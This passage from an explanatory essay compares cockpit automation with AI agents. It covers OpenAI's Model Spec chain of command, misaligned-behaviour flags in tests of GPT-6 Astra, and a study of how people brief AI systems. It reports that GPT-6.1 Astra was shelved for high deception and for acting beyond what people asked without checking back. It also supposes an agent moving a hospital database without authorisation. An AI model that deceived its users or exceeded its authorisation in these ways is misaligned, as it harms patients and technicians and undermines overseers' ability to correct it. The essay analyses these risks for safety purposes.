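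The same reasoning can lead an agent to do things nobody authorised. It might infer that the technician's real goal is a working server and move the patient database to another machine. Like the deleted altitude limits, this would be an implementation conflict.

OpenAI tries to contain this with a chain of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. The firm that built the hospital's agent could forbid it to delete prescription records, and the technician could not lift that ban. OpenAI also wants its models to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The approach resembles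 an assistance game with fixed limits on how the model can act on its guesses about the user's goals. The Germanwings crash showed that some of those limits have to hold whatever the user wants.

The Spec states aims and cannot show how often models meet them. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case. On the hospital server, a technician is more likely to need help with a hard case, such as a file whose purpose nobody remembers, than with an easy one, such as a file named "prescription audit".

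### Staying within what the user authorised

OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, in tests, the model was better at staying within its authority than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran both models through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

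Astra drew half as many such flags as Sol, which is an improvement, but that comparison does not give the rate at which either model draws them. If Sol had drawn one on one task in 100, Astra would still have drawn about 270 across 54,000 tasks. In software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the number of cases and the damage from each matter more than the comparison with an older model.

The next version showed that such progress can reverse. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

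Each of these faults undermines one of the remedies that Woods and his colleagues proposed for the cockpit. A deceptive model defeats observability because it can give its user a clear but false account of its work. The Strasbourg display, by contrast, was accurate but easy to misread. An agent that continues without checking with its user defeats directability because the user gets little chance to redirect it.

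User training offers weak protection here. A technician can learn to limit an agent's permissions, keep backups and inspect the results. But no one can inspect every step of a task they delegated to save time, and a technician who relies on the agent's summary will miss whatever it leaves out. OpenAI's decision puts the duty on the developer, who can test a model thousands of times before anyone depends on it.

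Agents could avoid some overreach by asking more often, but they cannot ask about everything. Suppose an agent makes 200 choices during a job and judges its user's wishes correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets at least one choice wrong is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Now suppose the agent can identify the 20 choices it is least sure about, and that these contain nine-tenths of its errors. If it asks about those 20 and receives correct answers, the chance of at least one error in the whole job drops to about 18 per cent. Most of the benefit depends on how well the agent can judge which choices are doubtful.

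A fair test of this ability must count unnecessary questions as well as questions the agent should have asked but didn't. An agent that requested approval for all 200 choices would look perfectly obedient in a test of scope, but in daily use the technician would soon approve its requests without reading them.

### How people brief a machine they expect to be literal

People who already work with agents try to prevent these problems through how they write instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to imagine that they managed a team with a new member. Each chose a project that would take a few months and wrote two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. They had 20 minutes per brief, and the researchers varied which brief they wrote first.

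The briefs for AI averaged 346 words, and those for people averaged 175. Both usually covered the project's purpose and what would count as success. For a human colleague, participants tended to add little more than suggested directions and an invitation to contribute ideas, which Petridis and colleagues compare to handing over a compass. For the AI, they added detailed outputs, approved sources and points where it had to pause. One participant, planning a literature review, told the AI to wait for her approval of the search criteria before searching.

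They did this because they expected the AI to follow instructions literally and miss their point. A software engineer worried that an AI told only to "use a database" might pick a sophisticated one that would be very hard to maintain, whereas he expected a colleague to work out that the project needed something simple. Others feared that when an instruction was ambiguous, an AI would choose one direction and "steamroll right ahead". OpenAI later found similar behavior in GPT-6.1 Astra.

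The study measured participants' beliefs about AI rather than how AI behaves, since no system carried out any of the projects. The participants all worked at the researchers' institution and had long experience with AI tools. They were thinking of models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed. Their projects included a script-writing assistant and a home renovation, and none involved patients or an emergency.

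Still, the study shows how users' beliefs can shape the instructions they give a machine. Someone who expects a machine to take instructions literally puts their effort into spelling out steps, and each extra step is another chance to specify something they do not want. If the machine then follows every step, it confirms the belief. Detailed instructions are sensible when a wrong action would be dangerous, but on a long task they can also commit the agent to a plan that stops making sense halfway through. One participant seems to have felt this tension. He required a daily report from the AI, then gave it permission to explore "as broadly and widely as you see fit". None of the participants thought a human colleague needed to be told this.

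When describing an ideal AI, participants liked not having to motivate or persuade it as they would a human colleague, but they wanted it to examine the goal before starting, point out ambiguities and object to unclear requests. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent should first produce a rough draft of the result, then make a quick test run of the whole job, and check in when it reaches a milestone or a real ambiguity. A rough draft is especially useful to people who cannot say what they want until they see something they don't want. These proposals still need to be tested, since the researchers studied only the writing of briefs.

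### What carries over from the cockpit

Before it acts, an AI agent can restate the goal, the limits and the first irreversible step, much as pilots read back a clearance. If the agent wrote "I will delete all logs older than 90 days, including prescription changes", the technician at the hospital would have a good chance of noticing the problem. But a readback can reveal only misunderstandings that exist at that moment, and an agent may revise its plan many times afterwards.

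Research on human teams generally assumes that people who regularly check their understanding with each other will converge on a shared one. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that this holds when one partner is an AI agent that can change its course of action, produce fluent statements of uncertain truth, and behave differently after an update. The person and the agent might agree at every check while the person gradually loses control of the work. The paper is a theoretical commentary with no experiment, but it identifies a risk that a readback alone would not remove.

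Of the training practices used in cockpits, mode training transfers worst to general-purpose AI. A language model has no fixed list of modes to learn, and its developer can change its behaviour overnight by updating the model, its instructions or the tools it can use. Pilots take a new course when they move to a different type of aircraft, but users of an AI service may not know that the system has changed. Courses for these users will probably stay useful for longer if they teach habits that do not depend on one version, such as limiting permissions and checking important claims against an independent source.

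Practice with failures, which Hawley and colleagues wanted for Patriot crews, should transfer better. Hospitals could use the method from Qazi's second trial and plant errors in practice cases, then show physicians which errors they had accepted. Twenty hours that included many such cases might protect patients better than the same time spent mainly on explanation. Researchers could test this by giving one group of physicians the varied cases and another an ordinary course, then testing both groups on errors they had not seen.

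The contrast between Lee's participants and the Delft helicopter pilots suggests that people may be more likely to miss a machine's mistakes when they see its answer first. A physician could therefore write down a diagnosis before opening the model's recommendation, which would take some extra time but preserve an independent view.

In an emergency, such as a large fire, an incident commander may not have time to answer 20 questions or study a rough draft. As with the go-around switch, most of the communication has to happen beforehand, through agreed plans and limits on what the system may do by itself. With a language model, the commander can still change part of the plan in one spoken sentence, such as "keep everyone off the east stairs", without finding the right mode or menu. If it is unclear whether "everyone" includes the crew already on the stairs, the system should interrupt the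 commander to ask.
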